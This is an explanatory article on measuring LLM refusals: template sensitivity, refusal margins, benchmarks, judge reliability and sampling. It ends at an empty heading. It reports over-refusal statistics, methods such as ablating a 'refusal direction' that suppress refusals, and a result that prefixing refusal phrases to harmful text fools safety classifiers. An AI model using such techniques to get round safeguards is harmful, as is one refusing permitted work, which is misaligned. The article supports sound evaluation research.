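# Template Sensitivity and the Boundary Between Refusing and Complying in Language Models

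## Chat templates, refusals and what a decision boundary means here

A large language model continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama are language models trained further to answer questions in conversation and to decline some of them. Template sensitivity is the tendency of such a model to switch between answering and declining a request when the wording or surrounding text changes but the request still asks for the same thing. The change may be a reworded sentence, a different instruction at the start of the conversation, a missing marker between two messages or a new label for who is speaking.

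A model can err by refusing a harmless question, which fails the person who asked it, or by answering a dangerous one, which may help someone do damage. Developers measure how often both errors occur, but they do so with one arrangement of text around each request, and the rates may be different with another.

The question "How do I kill a Python process?" contains a violent verb but is harmless, because killing a process in computing means stopping a running program. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of prompts for catching needless refusals, contrasts killing a Python process with killing a person, a small edit that turns a safe request into an unsafe one.

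### From a conversation to one sequence of tokens

A chat window shows a conversation as separate messages with names beside them, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used model library, explains that a chat model continues this sequence like any other language model. Software therefore has to convert the conversation into that sequence first, using a fixed pattern called the chat template. The template supplies control tokens, which are reserved vocabulary items that mark structure, and role names, which label the source of each stretch of text.

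The table shows a system message ("You are a helpful assistant.") followed by the Python question in two formats, each read from top to bottom. One is a template from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), derived from ChatML (Chat Markup Language), OpenAI's early attempt at a standard. The other comes from Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation.

| Part of the sequence | ChatML style | Llama 3.1 style |
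| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | beginning-of-sequence token, if the model has one | begin-of-text token |
| System header | turn-start token, the word "system", line break | start-of-header token, the word "system", end-of-header token, blank line |
| System message | You are a helpful assistant. | You are a helpful assistant. |
| Close | turn-end token, line break | end-of-turn token |
| User header | turn-start token, the word "user", line break | start-of-header token, the word "user", end-of-header token, blank line |
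| Request | How do I kill a Python process? | How do I kill a Python process? |
| Close (template region) | turn-end token, line break | end-of-turn token |
| Assistant header (template region) | turn-start token, the word "assistant", line break | start-of-header token, the word "assistant", end-of-header token, blank line |

The model's first new token comes directly after the last row. In ChatML, the turn-start token opens a message, the role name follows as ordinary text, and the turn-end token closes the message. Llama 3.1 instead puts the role name between two header tokens. It also has a separate end-of-message token, which marks a pause in the model's turn while the surrounding software runs a tool. Meta's example adds a knowledge cut-off date and the current date to the system message, so a developer who copies the format exactly can include lines they never thought of as part of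 the prompt.

These details differ even between closely related models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model but use different markers, according to Hugging Face. Meta renamed the header and end-of-turn tokens between Llama 3 and Llama 4, according to its *Model Cards & Prompt formats*.

The traditional roles are system, for instructions the user normally does not see; user, for the person's messages; and assistant, for the model's replies. Llama 3.1 adds a role for tool output, labeled "ipython" for historical reasons. Some providers have a developer role for the company that builds a product on the model, and reasoning models mark off the reasoning they write before the reply. All these labels are tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark. The model can distinguish an operator's instruction from a user's only by these tokens and the content of the message.

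The last two rows of the table are the template region, the tokens between the end of the request and the first token of the reply. These tokens are the same for every request. But each position in this kind of language model draws only on earlier positions, so the template tokens after the Python question can carry information about it, while those at the start of the sequence cannot. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, therefore limit the term "template region" to the tokens after the request, and argue that in many models the decision whether to refuse depends heavily on them. The region is five tokens long in Llama 3, which is why Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, find the end-of-turn token at the fifth position from the end of the prompt.

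Without the assistant header, the sequence ends with a finished user message. According to Hugging Face, the model may then continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

### How refusal comes to depend on the format

Training on raw text produces a base model, which has no prompt format, as Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* notes. Such a model might continue the Python question with three more questions, as if the text came from a forum. In post-training, developers then teach the model to refuse, and Lambert reports that every stage of this training uses text formatted with the template.

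In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations that include a good reply. For safety, developers pair unsafe requests with a refusal or a safe alternative answer. The training loss usually counts only the reply. Suppose an example contains a request for help with a burglary, then the template region, then "I can't help with that." Training raises the probability of each token in the reply given everything before it, which in every example includes the template tokens. Strictly speaking, the model learns to refuse unsafe requests in this format. The examples don't include the same requests without the header or with another model's markers, so whether the model would refuse those depends on how it generalises.

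*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each consisting of supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt and shifts probability from the rejected reply to the preferred one. The safety data contained adversarial prompts, which try to draw out a harmful reply, and similar-looking prompts that should get a helpful one. Meta left the header and end-of-turn tokens out of the DPO loss, although the model still read them, because including them sometimes made the model repeat itself at the end of a reply or stop abruptly.

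### Refusals, half-answers and needless refusals

A refusal is a reply that declines to do what the user asked, but labelling real replies requires a more precise rule. Röttger and colleagues count any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, even if the answer is wrong, and a reply that only suggests an alternative as full refusal. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, a reply with the wrong command is full compliance, and one that only recommends talking to a colleague is full refusal. Partial compliance, which they call partial refusal, combines the two, as when a reply objects to killing but still gives the command.

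*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses a finer scheme with four types of refusal and five of compliance, including selective refusal and compliance with a disclaimer. A yes-or-no refusal rate has to count such replies as either refusals or compliance, and two studies that count them differently will report different rates for identical behaviour.

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues include requests that are incomplete, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person with a body. A reply declining any of these could naturally open with "I can't", so counting that phrase does not isolate safety refusals.

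Some providers run a separate classifier that stops a request before or during the reply, so an apparent refusal may not come from the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports classifier blocks and model refusals separately for Anthropic's Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of prompts that tend to provoke needless refusals. The classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model wrote a refusal to another 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the apparent refusals. Researchers studying how the model responds to its template should log these blocks and exclude them from the analysis.

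False refusal, or over-refusal, is refusal of a request that is safe to answer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* counts a refusal as false if a plausible, safe response was possible, as it clearly was for the Python question. The opposite error is answering a harmful request. The share of harmful requests that a model answers is its harmful-compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate.

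*Llama 2* (2023) uses "borderline" for prompts that look adversarial but are not, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. The right response to such prompts is never in doubt. It is more useful to apply the word more widely, to any request whose wording or purpose leaves it unclear whether the model should answer. People make that judgement about the request. Whether a given model is undecided is a separate fact about the model, and the two can differ greatly. For example, a model might refuse the Python question 99 times in 100. It would be far from undecided, even though the question is safe on any careful reading.

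### The boundary as a probability

Models normally choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same input can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. Let p(x) be the probability that a model refuses input x, where x is the whole sequence in the table, including the control tokens. The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which p(x) = 0.5. The Python question by itself is therefore not on either side of the boundary, because x also includes the system message and the template.

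The margin says how far an input lies from the boundary. Its unit is the log-odds of refusal:

m(x) = ln( p(x) / (1 − p(x)) )

A positive margin means the model is more likely to refuse than to comply, a negative margin means the reverse, and a margin of 0 is the boundary. The probability of refusal is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin.

Log-odds are useful because they separate the size of a shift from its effect on the refusal rate. Suppose a shorter system message raises the margin by 1. A prompt with a 50% refusal rate then goes to 73%. If the message lowers the margin by 1 instead, a prompt with a 99% refusal rate drops only to 97.3%. The table gives the results of downward shifts of 1 and 3 from several starting points.

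| Refusal probability at the start | Margin at the start | After a shift of −1 | After a shift of −3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 26.9% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 76.8% | 30.9% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 97.3% | 83.1% |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 99.7% | 98.0% |

For a small shift, the change in probability is roughly the shift times p(1 − p), a factor of 0.25 at the boundary and about 0.01 at 99%. Two fresh samples of one unchanged prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at the boundary and about 2% at 99%. So a flip, meaning a change of outcome between refusal and compliance, happens easily near the boundary and is weak evidence there of how strong the change was. A flip on a prompt that started at 99.9% would be a much more serious finding.

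This is an idealisation, since nothing guarantees that dropping a control token shifts every prompt by the same amount. But if it roughly holds, flips should cluster among the few prompts that already drew both refusals and answers. Such prompts do seem to be rare. The screening in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* started with 7,664 distinct prompts from public refusal benchmarks and ended with between 9 and 144 such prompts, depending on the model, which is under 2% in each of six models. The first pass took only one sample per prompt, so it probably missed some. Older evidence is similar. In *Llama 2*, false refusals were rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05% even with the most safety data in the mix, and much more common on prompts that merely looked dangerous.

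Percentage points can also understate a change. If a shift of 1 in log-odds lowers refusal of a harmful request from 99% to 97.3%, compliance rises from 1% to 2.7%. Over a million such requests, that is about 26,700 harmful answers instead of 10,000. Far from the boundary, a shift of this size hardly changes what a typical user sees, but it multiplies the probability of the rare outcome by nearly e, or about 2.7.

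Estimating p(x) directly means drawing many replies and labelling them. A cheaper route reads the model's probabilities for the first token of the reply. *Steering to Say No* (2026), which concerns models that take images as well as text, adds up the probability of tokens typical of refusals, such as "Sorry" and "I", and takes its log-odds against all other tokens:

score(x) = ln( total probability of refusal tokens ) − ln( total probability of all other tokens )

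The score can change smoothly even where the refusal rate would stay at 0% or 100%, so it detects shifts in the margin that don't change the model's reply. It is still a proxy, since many helpful answers also begin with "I". *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* tested a similar score, the log-probability of the opening "I can't", against 11,000 labelled replies from a small Llama model. About 88% of the refusals began with that phrase. On a balanced sample, the score reached an AUROC of 0.764 (the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, with 0.5 being guessing). That is accurate enough to follow a trend across many prompts, but not to tell whether a particular prompt was refused.

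The shortcut fails more thoroughly for reasoning models, because they can write pages of reasoning between the template region and the reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sampled five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then five replies from each chain. This distinguishes cases that a single refusal rate would merge. A prompt refused 50% of the time may have chains that each leave the outcome open, or it may have some chains that always end in refusal and others that never do. In the second case, the boundary separates chains of thought, and each chain determines whether the model refuses. To study the model's internals, the paper then kept only prompts with the same outcome in at least 80% of replies. This makes comparisons cleaner but discards the prompts nearest the boundary.

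### Hidden states, probes, patching and the refusal direction

Behaviour shows that a control token moved the margin, but finding out how requires looking at the numbers inside the model. A transformer, the design behind current language models, turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at each position. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier positions, and another processes each position by itself. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state, an activation or a representation. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the final hidden state at the last position. Before the reply begins, that position is in the template region.

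A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states to read off one property, for instance whether the model is about to refuse. The usual form is linear. It multiplies the hidden state h by a learned vector w, adds a constant b, and treats the result as log-odds:

estimated margin = w · h + b

For a linear probe, the boundary is a flat surface in the space of hidden states, and the margin is proportional to the distance from it. A successful probe shows that the information is present at the probed layer and position, but not that the model uses it.

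Activation patching tests for use. The researcher runs the model on one input, stores a hidden state, and then runs it on a second input with the stored state written over the one that would have arisen there. Leong and colleagues define the effect as a difference in some measure of the outcome:

effect = measure on the second input with the replacement − measure on the second input without it

In an invented example, the stored state comes from "How do I restart a Python process?" and the second input is the question about killing one. If replacing the state lowers the margin of refusal from 1.5 to −0.5, the effect is −2 and the refusal probability falls from 82% to 38%. The replaced state therefore carried information that affected the decision. Repeating this across positions and layers shows which states the decision depends on. The two inputs should have the same number of tokens so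 that their positions correspond, and Leong and colleagues matched their pairs this way.

The refusal direction compresses the difference between refusing and complying into a single vector. It goes back to Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The recipe is a difference in means. Pick a layer and a token position, collect the hidden states h(x) for a set H of harmful prompts and a set N of harmless ones, and subtract the averages:

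r = (1/|H|) Σ h(x) over x in H − (1/|N|) Σ h(x) over x in N

Two standard interventions use r̂, the same vector scaled to length 1. The first adds a multiple of r̂ to the state, giving h + αr̂, which pushes the model towards refusal. The second removes the state's component along r̂, giving h − (r̂ · h)r̂. Arditi and colleagues found one direction in each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters whose removal suppressed refusals of harmful requests and whose addition caused refusals of harmless ones.

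The choice of prompts for the two averages matters more than the simple formula suggests. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses prompts the model refused and prompts it did not, instead of harmful and harmless prompts. For a well-behaved model the two splits are nearly the same, but they differ on the cases of interest here. For example, a refused question about Python processes counts as harmless in one split and as refused in the other. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, extracted a direction for harmfulness at the user's instruction and another for refusal at the tokens after it, and found that the two directions could vary separately.

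The difference in means also differs from a probe's vector w, although both look like "the direction of refusal". *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares them on refusals and wrong answers. The cosine between them was 0.46, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, compared with about 0.02 for random directions in a space of that size. The difference in means picked up incidental differences in topic between the two groups. The probe gave less weight to directions in which the hidden states vary widely anyway, and kept more of what separates individual cases.

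Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of eleven sets of prompts that call for some kind of refusal. Typical cosines between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, so it is too strong to say that the model stores a "single direction". However, adding any one of the eleven raised refusals on harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same proportion, and mainly the style of the refusal differed.

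## Choosing test requests, labelling the answers and repeating each prompt

A measured refusal rate depends on which requests the researcher sends, how they label the replies and how many times they run each prompt. Any of these choices can produce an apparent flip between refusing and complying, or hide a real one, without any change to the template. The researcher therefore has to settle them before attributing a change in behaviour to a control token.

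### Requests near the boundary

Models rarely refuse ordinary questions, so test sets focus on requests that look dangerous but are harmless. Röttger and colleagues wrote the 250 safe prompts of XSTest by hand, 25 for each of ten ways in which a harmless request can resemble a harmful one. Some use a word with two meanings, as in killing a Python process. Others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime or a fictional character's password. XSTest also includes 200 unsafe counterparts, so that a model that answers everything cannot get a perfect score.

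Pairing safe prompts with similar unsafe ones helps explain why a model refuses. A model that refuses to answer questions about both killing a process and killing a person is probably reacting to the word "kill". Llama 2 70B, run with its original system prompt, fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts set in safe contexts such as games and partly refused the other one. Across all 250 safe prompts, it fully refused 38% and partly refused another 21.6%.

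Current models refuse very few of the safe prompts in XSTest. In August 2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and each refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of these prompts, or one to seven prompts. A template change that doubled a model's refusal rate might therefore add only one refusal. Röttger and colleagues also warn that XSTest is better at exposing a weakness than at ruling one out, since its questions are short, in English and asked in a single turn.

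Larger sets rely on models to write the prompts. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, had a lightly restricted model write harmful requests and rewrite each one into five that should be safe but still look suspicious. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe, leaving 80,000 prompts. When checked against expert labels, the vote passed 16% of harmful prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the rewrites were harmful, 1.8% of the final set would be too. That would be around 1,400 prompts on which a refusal is correct but counts as an error.

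OR-Bench-Hard is a subset of about 1,000 prompts that several of the strongest models of the time had refused. It still separates current models, with refusal rates from 6.2% to 32.8% in the August 2026 screen. A newer set called FalseReject also separates them, with rates from 15.2% to 45.2%. Because the OR-Bench-Hard prompts were chosen for having been refused, the subset over-represents the particular mistakes of the models that refused them, and a rate measured on it does not estimate how often a typical user meets a refusal.

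Researchers who select prompts near one model's boundary face a similar problem. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* re-asked refused prompts four times and kept those with mixed outcomes. The compliance rate on these prompts was 42.3% in the replies used for selection but only 23.1% in fresh replies, because some prompts had produced mixed outcomes by chance. Researchers can avoid this bias by selecting prompts with one batch of replies and measuring compliance with another.

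For a specialised use, a researcher may need test requests graded by risk. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 triples of protein-design tasks. Each triple applies one task to a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen and one from a toxin or tightly regulated organism. Public lists determine which of these three tiers a protein belongs to. Across 19 models, refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. The triples are meant to vary only the protein, but in the printed example the phrasing and the named software also differ. Because models are so sensitive to wording, a change in refusal within that triple may not be due to the protein alone.

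### Why a model's rank changes with the benchmark

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open models on four benchmarks and collected more than 7.1 million replies. Besides OR-Bench and XSTest, it used ToxiGen, which contains hateful and harmless statements about demographic groups, and BOLD, which consists mostly of harmless text openings from Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of benign prompts that each of five models refused.

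| Model | OR-Bench | XSTest | ToxiGen | BOLD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7 | 1.6 | 50.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1 | 4.2 | 17.1 | 2.8 |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Jais-7B | 3.1 | 4.9 | 31.4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Airavata, a model from India, refused more of OR-Bench than any other model in the audit, but at least eleven others refused more of XSTest. One of them, Falcon3, refused about the same share of both. Sampling error does not explain the reversal between these two models, because their 95% intervals on XSTest, about 1.5 points either side for Airavata and 3.5 for Falcon3, are far from overlapping.

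Al Hasan and Biswas describe OR-Bench as a test of ambiguous intent, while XSTest checks whether a model can use context to settle the meaning of an alarming word. Llama 2 failed to do this in one reply to the Python question, where it declined to help "kill any living being, including a Python process". Al Hasan and Biswas do not establish why Airavata in particular behaves so differently on the two sets. The chat template may also affect comparisons between models, because models without their own template received a standard substitute.

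The audit found almost no correlation across models between refusing benign prompts and producing harmful content (r = −0.03). Airavata often did both, giving harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. By contrast, Cui and colleagues had found a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones. The results disagree less than they appear to, because Cui and colleagues counted refusals of toxic prompts, whereas the audit counted only harmful content. A model that engaged with a toxic prompt and corrected its premise therefore scored well in the audit but badly on OR-Bench. The two studies also tested largely different models.

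The safest way to test templates is to compare two formats on the same model and the same prompts, and to report results separately for each benchmark, because an average over benchmarks would depend mainly on how many prompts each one contributed. Tests of wording also need paraphrase clusters, meaning several phrasings of each request.

### What counts as a refusal

The simplest way to label replies is to search them for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Röttger and colleagues found that this counted a GPT-4 reply about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it began by expressing sympathy. Phrase matching can also undercount refusals. In the August 2026 screen, it put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, against 20.9% according to two judge models (language models instructed to label replies), because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For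 Opus 5, which tends to refuse conversationally, phrase matching gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%. GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was therefore nearly five times Opus 5's under phrase matching, but less than twice Opus 5's under the judges' labels.

Published checks of phrase matching disagree widely:

- Cui and colleagues found differences of only 1.2 and 2.4 percentage points from GPT-4's labels for two models of 2024.
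- Joad and colleagues found 90.0% agreement with human labels on XSTest replies, compared with 96.3% for WildGuard, an open safety classifier that also detects refusals.
- *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of refusals of cybersecurity requests, found 80.0% agreement, with the phrases over-counting refusals.
- Glass and Miron (2026), in *CompOrca*, found that the most common phrase list caught only 4.1% of the failures to answer that humans had marked in a general training corpus.

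Much of this spread comes from what each study was designed to detect. A typical case in Glass and Miron's corpus is a reading question whose passage does not contain the answer, and most of the cases are not safety refusals. The spread also depends on how formulaic each model's refusals are, so a phrase list needs checking again for each new model. The list needs checking for each template too, because if a missing header changes a model's opening words but not the substance of its answer, phrase matching will produce a false flip.

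A harm classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard 3 cannot substitute for a refusal check, because it classifies text only as safe or unsafe. A refusal to explain how to stop a Python process is safe text. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that such a classifier will therefore miss false refusals by design.

Human coding gives the most trustworthy labels, provided the coders have a clear rule. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told coders to label each reply by what it delivers rather than what it announces, since models sometimes declare a refusal and then answer. After three rounds of pilot coding, two coders sorted a validation set of 100 replies into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance, and agreed on every reply. A judge model using the same codebook matched 95 of the 100 final labels. This agreement shows that people can apply the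 rule consistently, but another research group might have written a different rule.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* adds a fourth label, "clarify", for replies that ask the user for needed information instead of doing or declining the task. If a model responds to the Python question only by asking which operating system the user has, the reply is labelled "clarify", but if it gives the command for Linux and then asks, it has complied. Correcting a false premise counts as answering a request for information, but not a request for a text. One author labelled 100 replies, most of them chosen because they were hard, without seeing the judges' verdicts. Where the two judges agreed, they matched the author on 91.0% of replies, and in seven of the eight mismatches they chose refusal where the author had chosen compliance.

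For its single compliance rate, the same paper counts a reply as compliance only if both judges label it compliance, so any disagreement counts as non-compliance. This is a strict measure of compliance, but subtracting it from 100% does not give a refusal rate, because clarifications and half-answers would then count as refusals. A better practice for template tests is to report the share of each label, then calculate the refusal rate twice, counting partial answers first as refusals and then as compliance. If a template has an effect in only one calculation, it has mostly changed how often the model half-answers. Such replies are too common to ignore, since Weidener and colleagues found that half of 18 leading models tended to hedge but still help on the study's highest-risk prompts.

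### How far the labels depend on the judge

The wording of a judge model's instructions can affect the measured result as much as the behaviour under study. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one reply from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then labelled the same replies under 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the 12 versions.

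Some versions had the judge check each claim separately, others had it assess the reply as a whole, and some gave it an expert persona. These deliberate differences mattered less than incidental phrasing. Among three versions with the same structure and kind of persona, DeepSeek V3's rate still varied by 20.1 points. The effect differed widely between models, and GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points. The rate for requests about copyrighted material, a quarter of the set, varied by 39.6 points, while the rate for every other topic varied by at most 5.4. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from unsettled questions, such as whether paraphrasing a protected text is harmful at all. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which version was right.

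Judges are far more consistent about refusals than about harm. Al Hasan and Biswas had two judge models label every reply. Across models and benchmarks, the judges' false-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge found harmful compliance in 0.11% of cases and the other in 1.12%. One author examined 50 replies on which the judges disagreed, and reports siding with one judge in 47 cases and the other in 41. These counts add up to 88, which is impossible if the judges gave different labels each time, so the check does little to show which judge to trust.

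A researcher can measure how much a judge's wording matters before relying on it. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, ran each judge four times on every item, twice with one wording of the instructions and twice with another. The score is a difference:

wording effect = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between identical runs

If a judge gives the same label to 97% of replies when its prompt is repeated but only 91% when the prompt is reworded, rewording lowers agreement by 6 points. Without the repeated runs, all 9 points of disagreement would look like an effect of wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret the score when a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time, because its agreement is already so low that rewording can reduce it little further. They tested general tasks such as rating summaries, so their effect sizes may not hold for refusals,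 but the procedure still applies.

Running the judge several times and taking a majority vote does little to improve accuracy. Glass and Miron labelled 4.2 million examples five times each with one judge. Of the examples that any given pass marked as non-compliant, between 52% and 60% got a different label in at least one other pass. On 450 examples with human labels, the majority vote was correct 82.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% for a single pass at temperature 0. Accuracy was higher, at 92.0%, for the 300 examples on which all five passes agreed. Repeating the judge helps identify replies that are difficult to label, but a vote does not settle how to label them, because the judge's systematic errors recur in every pass. A study of the boundary should send these replies to human coders rather than drop them, since they include many of the borderline cases it is about.

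### Classifiers that mistake a refusal phrase for safety

A more specific flaw in some safety classifiers is that they can learn to treat refusal phrases as a sign of safety. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined the data used to train WildGuard. Of its 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". The data therefore contains no examples of responses that refuse in words but still do harm.

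To test this, Feng and colleagues inserted a stock refusal sentence at the start of responses that humans had labelled harmful. For 37.7% of the responses, at least one of three such sentences changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. WildGuard had labelled only 67.4% of them harmful to begin with, so it lost more than half of its correct detections. Three control sentences, including one about the capital of France, changed the verdict on only 0.7%. Two classifiers built on a dataset with more varied safe responses changed their verdicts on about 5% when given the refusal sentences, hardly more than they did with the control sentences.

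Switching off a small set of components inside seven classifiers reduced the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4% without retraining. Until such repairs are common, the flaw matters for anyone testing templates, because an altered template might produce a reply that starts to refuse and then complies. The inserted sentences also changed WildGuard's separate refusal label from compliance to refusal on 51.5% of the harmful responses. In the validation by Joad and colleagues, the replies that WildGuard labelled as refusals but that divided the human annotators were likewise partial answers. A quick safeguard is to hand-label a sample of replies that contain both a refusal phrase and substantial further text.

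### Repeating each prompt

Even with fixed requests and a reliable judge, one reply per prompt is a single draw from p(x). The temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures less probable tokens are chosen more often. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful requests through four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 replies. A judge model labelled every reply as refusal, partial or compliance. A request counted as flipping if its replies did not all get the same label. Averaged over the four models, 7.8% of requests flipped across the five seeds at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0.

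This definition is broad because it counts a change from refusal to partial answer the same as a change from refusal to compliance. When Larsen pooled all 20 replies to each prompt, 24.9% of prompts flipped. Treating partial answers as compliance reduced this to 17.8%, and treating them as refusals reduced it to 11.4%. Fewer than half of the unstable prompts therefore received both a full answer and either a partial answer or a refusal.

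A flip rate also grows with the number of replies. With two labels and n replies, a prompt that the model refuses with probability p flips with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time and otherwise complies, the chance of seeing both outcomes is 9.5% with two independent replies, 22.6% with five and 64.2% with twenty. Two studies can therefore report very different flip rates for the same model because one sampled more replies per prompt.

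Verdicts can flip even at temperature 0, where nothing should be random, because computers round when they add decimal numbers. The result depends slightly on the order of addition, which on a graphics processor can depend on which other prompts are in the same batch. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then diverges. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that only 12% to 58% of replies at temperature 0 repeated exactly from one run to another, and that 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts changed. In Larsen's data, Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text across all five seeds for 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

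The judge also added noise. For 154 prompts, Qwen's five replies were identical, yet the judge gave mixed labels on nine of them. At least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge rather than the model, so the 7.8% average somewhat overstates the models' own instability. For a template test, the obvious control is to run the unchanged template twice. If 3% of verdicts differ between those two runs, a 4% change under a new template is very little evidence that the template had an effect.

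Larsen also estimated, for Llama 3.1 8B only, how often the label of a single reply differs from the most common label among all 20 replies to the same prompt. This happened for about 7.6% of prompts when replies from all four temperatures were pooled. Within a single temperature, the error was 1.3% at 0 and 9.7% at 1.0, but there each reply was compared with the majority of only five replies, including itself.

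Near the boundary, one reply is much less reliable than these averages suggest. Suppose a model refuses a borderline prompt 70% of the time, so that the correct majority label is "refusal". One sample gives the wrong label 30% of the time. With five samples, the majority is wrong if there are zero, one or two refusals, and the probabilities are 0.2%, 2.8% and 13.2%, or 16% together. In general, for an odd number n of independent replies and p above 50%:

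P(wrong majority) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over k from 0 to (n − 1)/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n replies are refusals. The table gives the chance of a wrong majority label for three prompts.

| True refusal probability | 1 sample | 3 samples | 5 samples | 15 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 45% | 43% | 41% | 35% |
| 70% | 30% | 22% | 16% | 5% |
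| 90% | 10% | 3% | 1% | under 0.01% |

If the refusal probability is 55%, the majority label from even fifteen replies is little better than a guess. It also hides the more useful finding that the model refuses about half the time, so it is better to report the estimated probability with its uncertainty. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 12 percentage points for p = 70% and fifteen replies. A template that lowered this prompt's margin by 1 would reduce its refusal probability from 70% to 46%. A standard test needs roughly 65 replies under each template to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop on a single prompt.

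Majority labels are even worse for harmful requests, because they hide the rare compliant replies that matter most. A prompt that a model answers one time in ten gets the label "refusal" almost every time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) took 100 replies per prompt at each temperature and found some unsafe behaviour in every model. It argues that tests with three or fewer samples cannot measure this behaviour. If a model complies 1% of the time, three samples will miss it 97% of the time, and it takes 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one compliant reply.

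For an average over many prompts, however, adding prompts usually improves the estimate more than adding repeats. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* measured how much an earlier exchange changed Opus 5's compliance. With 60 prompts run once per condition, the 95% interval was ±12.9 points. With ten prompts run ten times each, it was ±19.4 points, despite the larger number of replies. Running all 60 prompts ten times narrowed it only to ±8.6 points, because most of the remaining variation came from real differences between prompts.

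## Rewording a request without changing what it asks for

Repeating a test prompt still tests only one way of asking for something. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to recommend doctors, nursing homes and other services in large American cities, using nine wordings of each question. One of the wordings asked for a list, and the model never refused it. For doctors and nursing homes, the model refused between 64% and 84% of the time when the wording asked for advice, such as which doctor it would pick for a family member. A benchmark with one wording per question could have reported a refusal rate of zero or of more than 80%, depending on the wording.

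The wording that always got an answer was not necessarily better, because the model answered from memory and only 4% of the doctors it recommended matched a clinician in the right city. Ibrahim and Zaki attribute even those matches to coincidences between common names, so a refusal was often more useful than the answer. If a model answers one paraphrase and refuses another, that suggests the wording mattered, but it doesn't show which response was right.

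### Building a set of paraphrases

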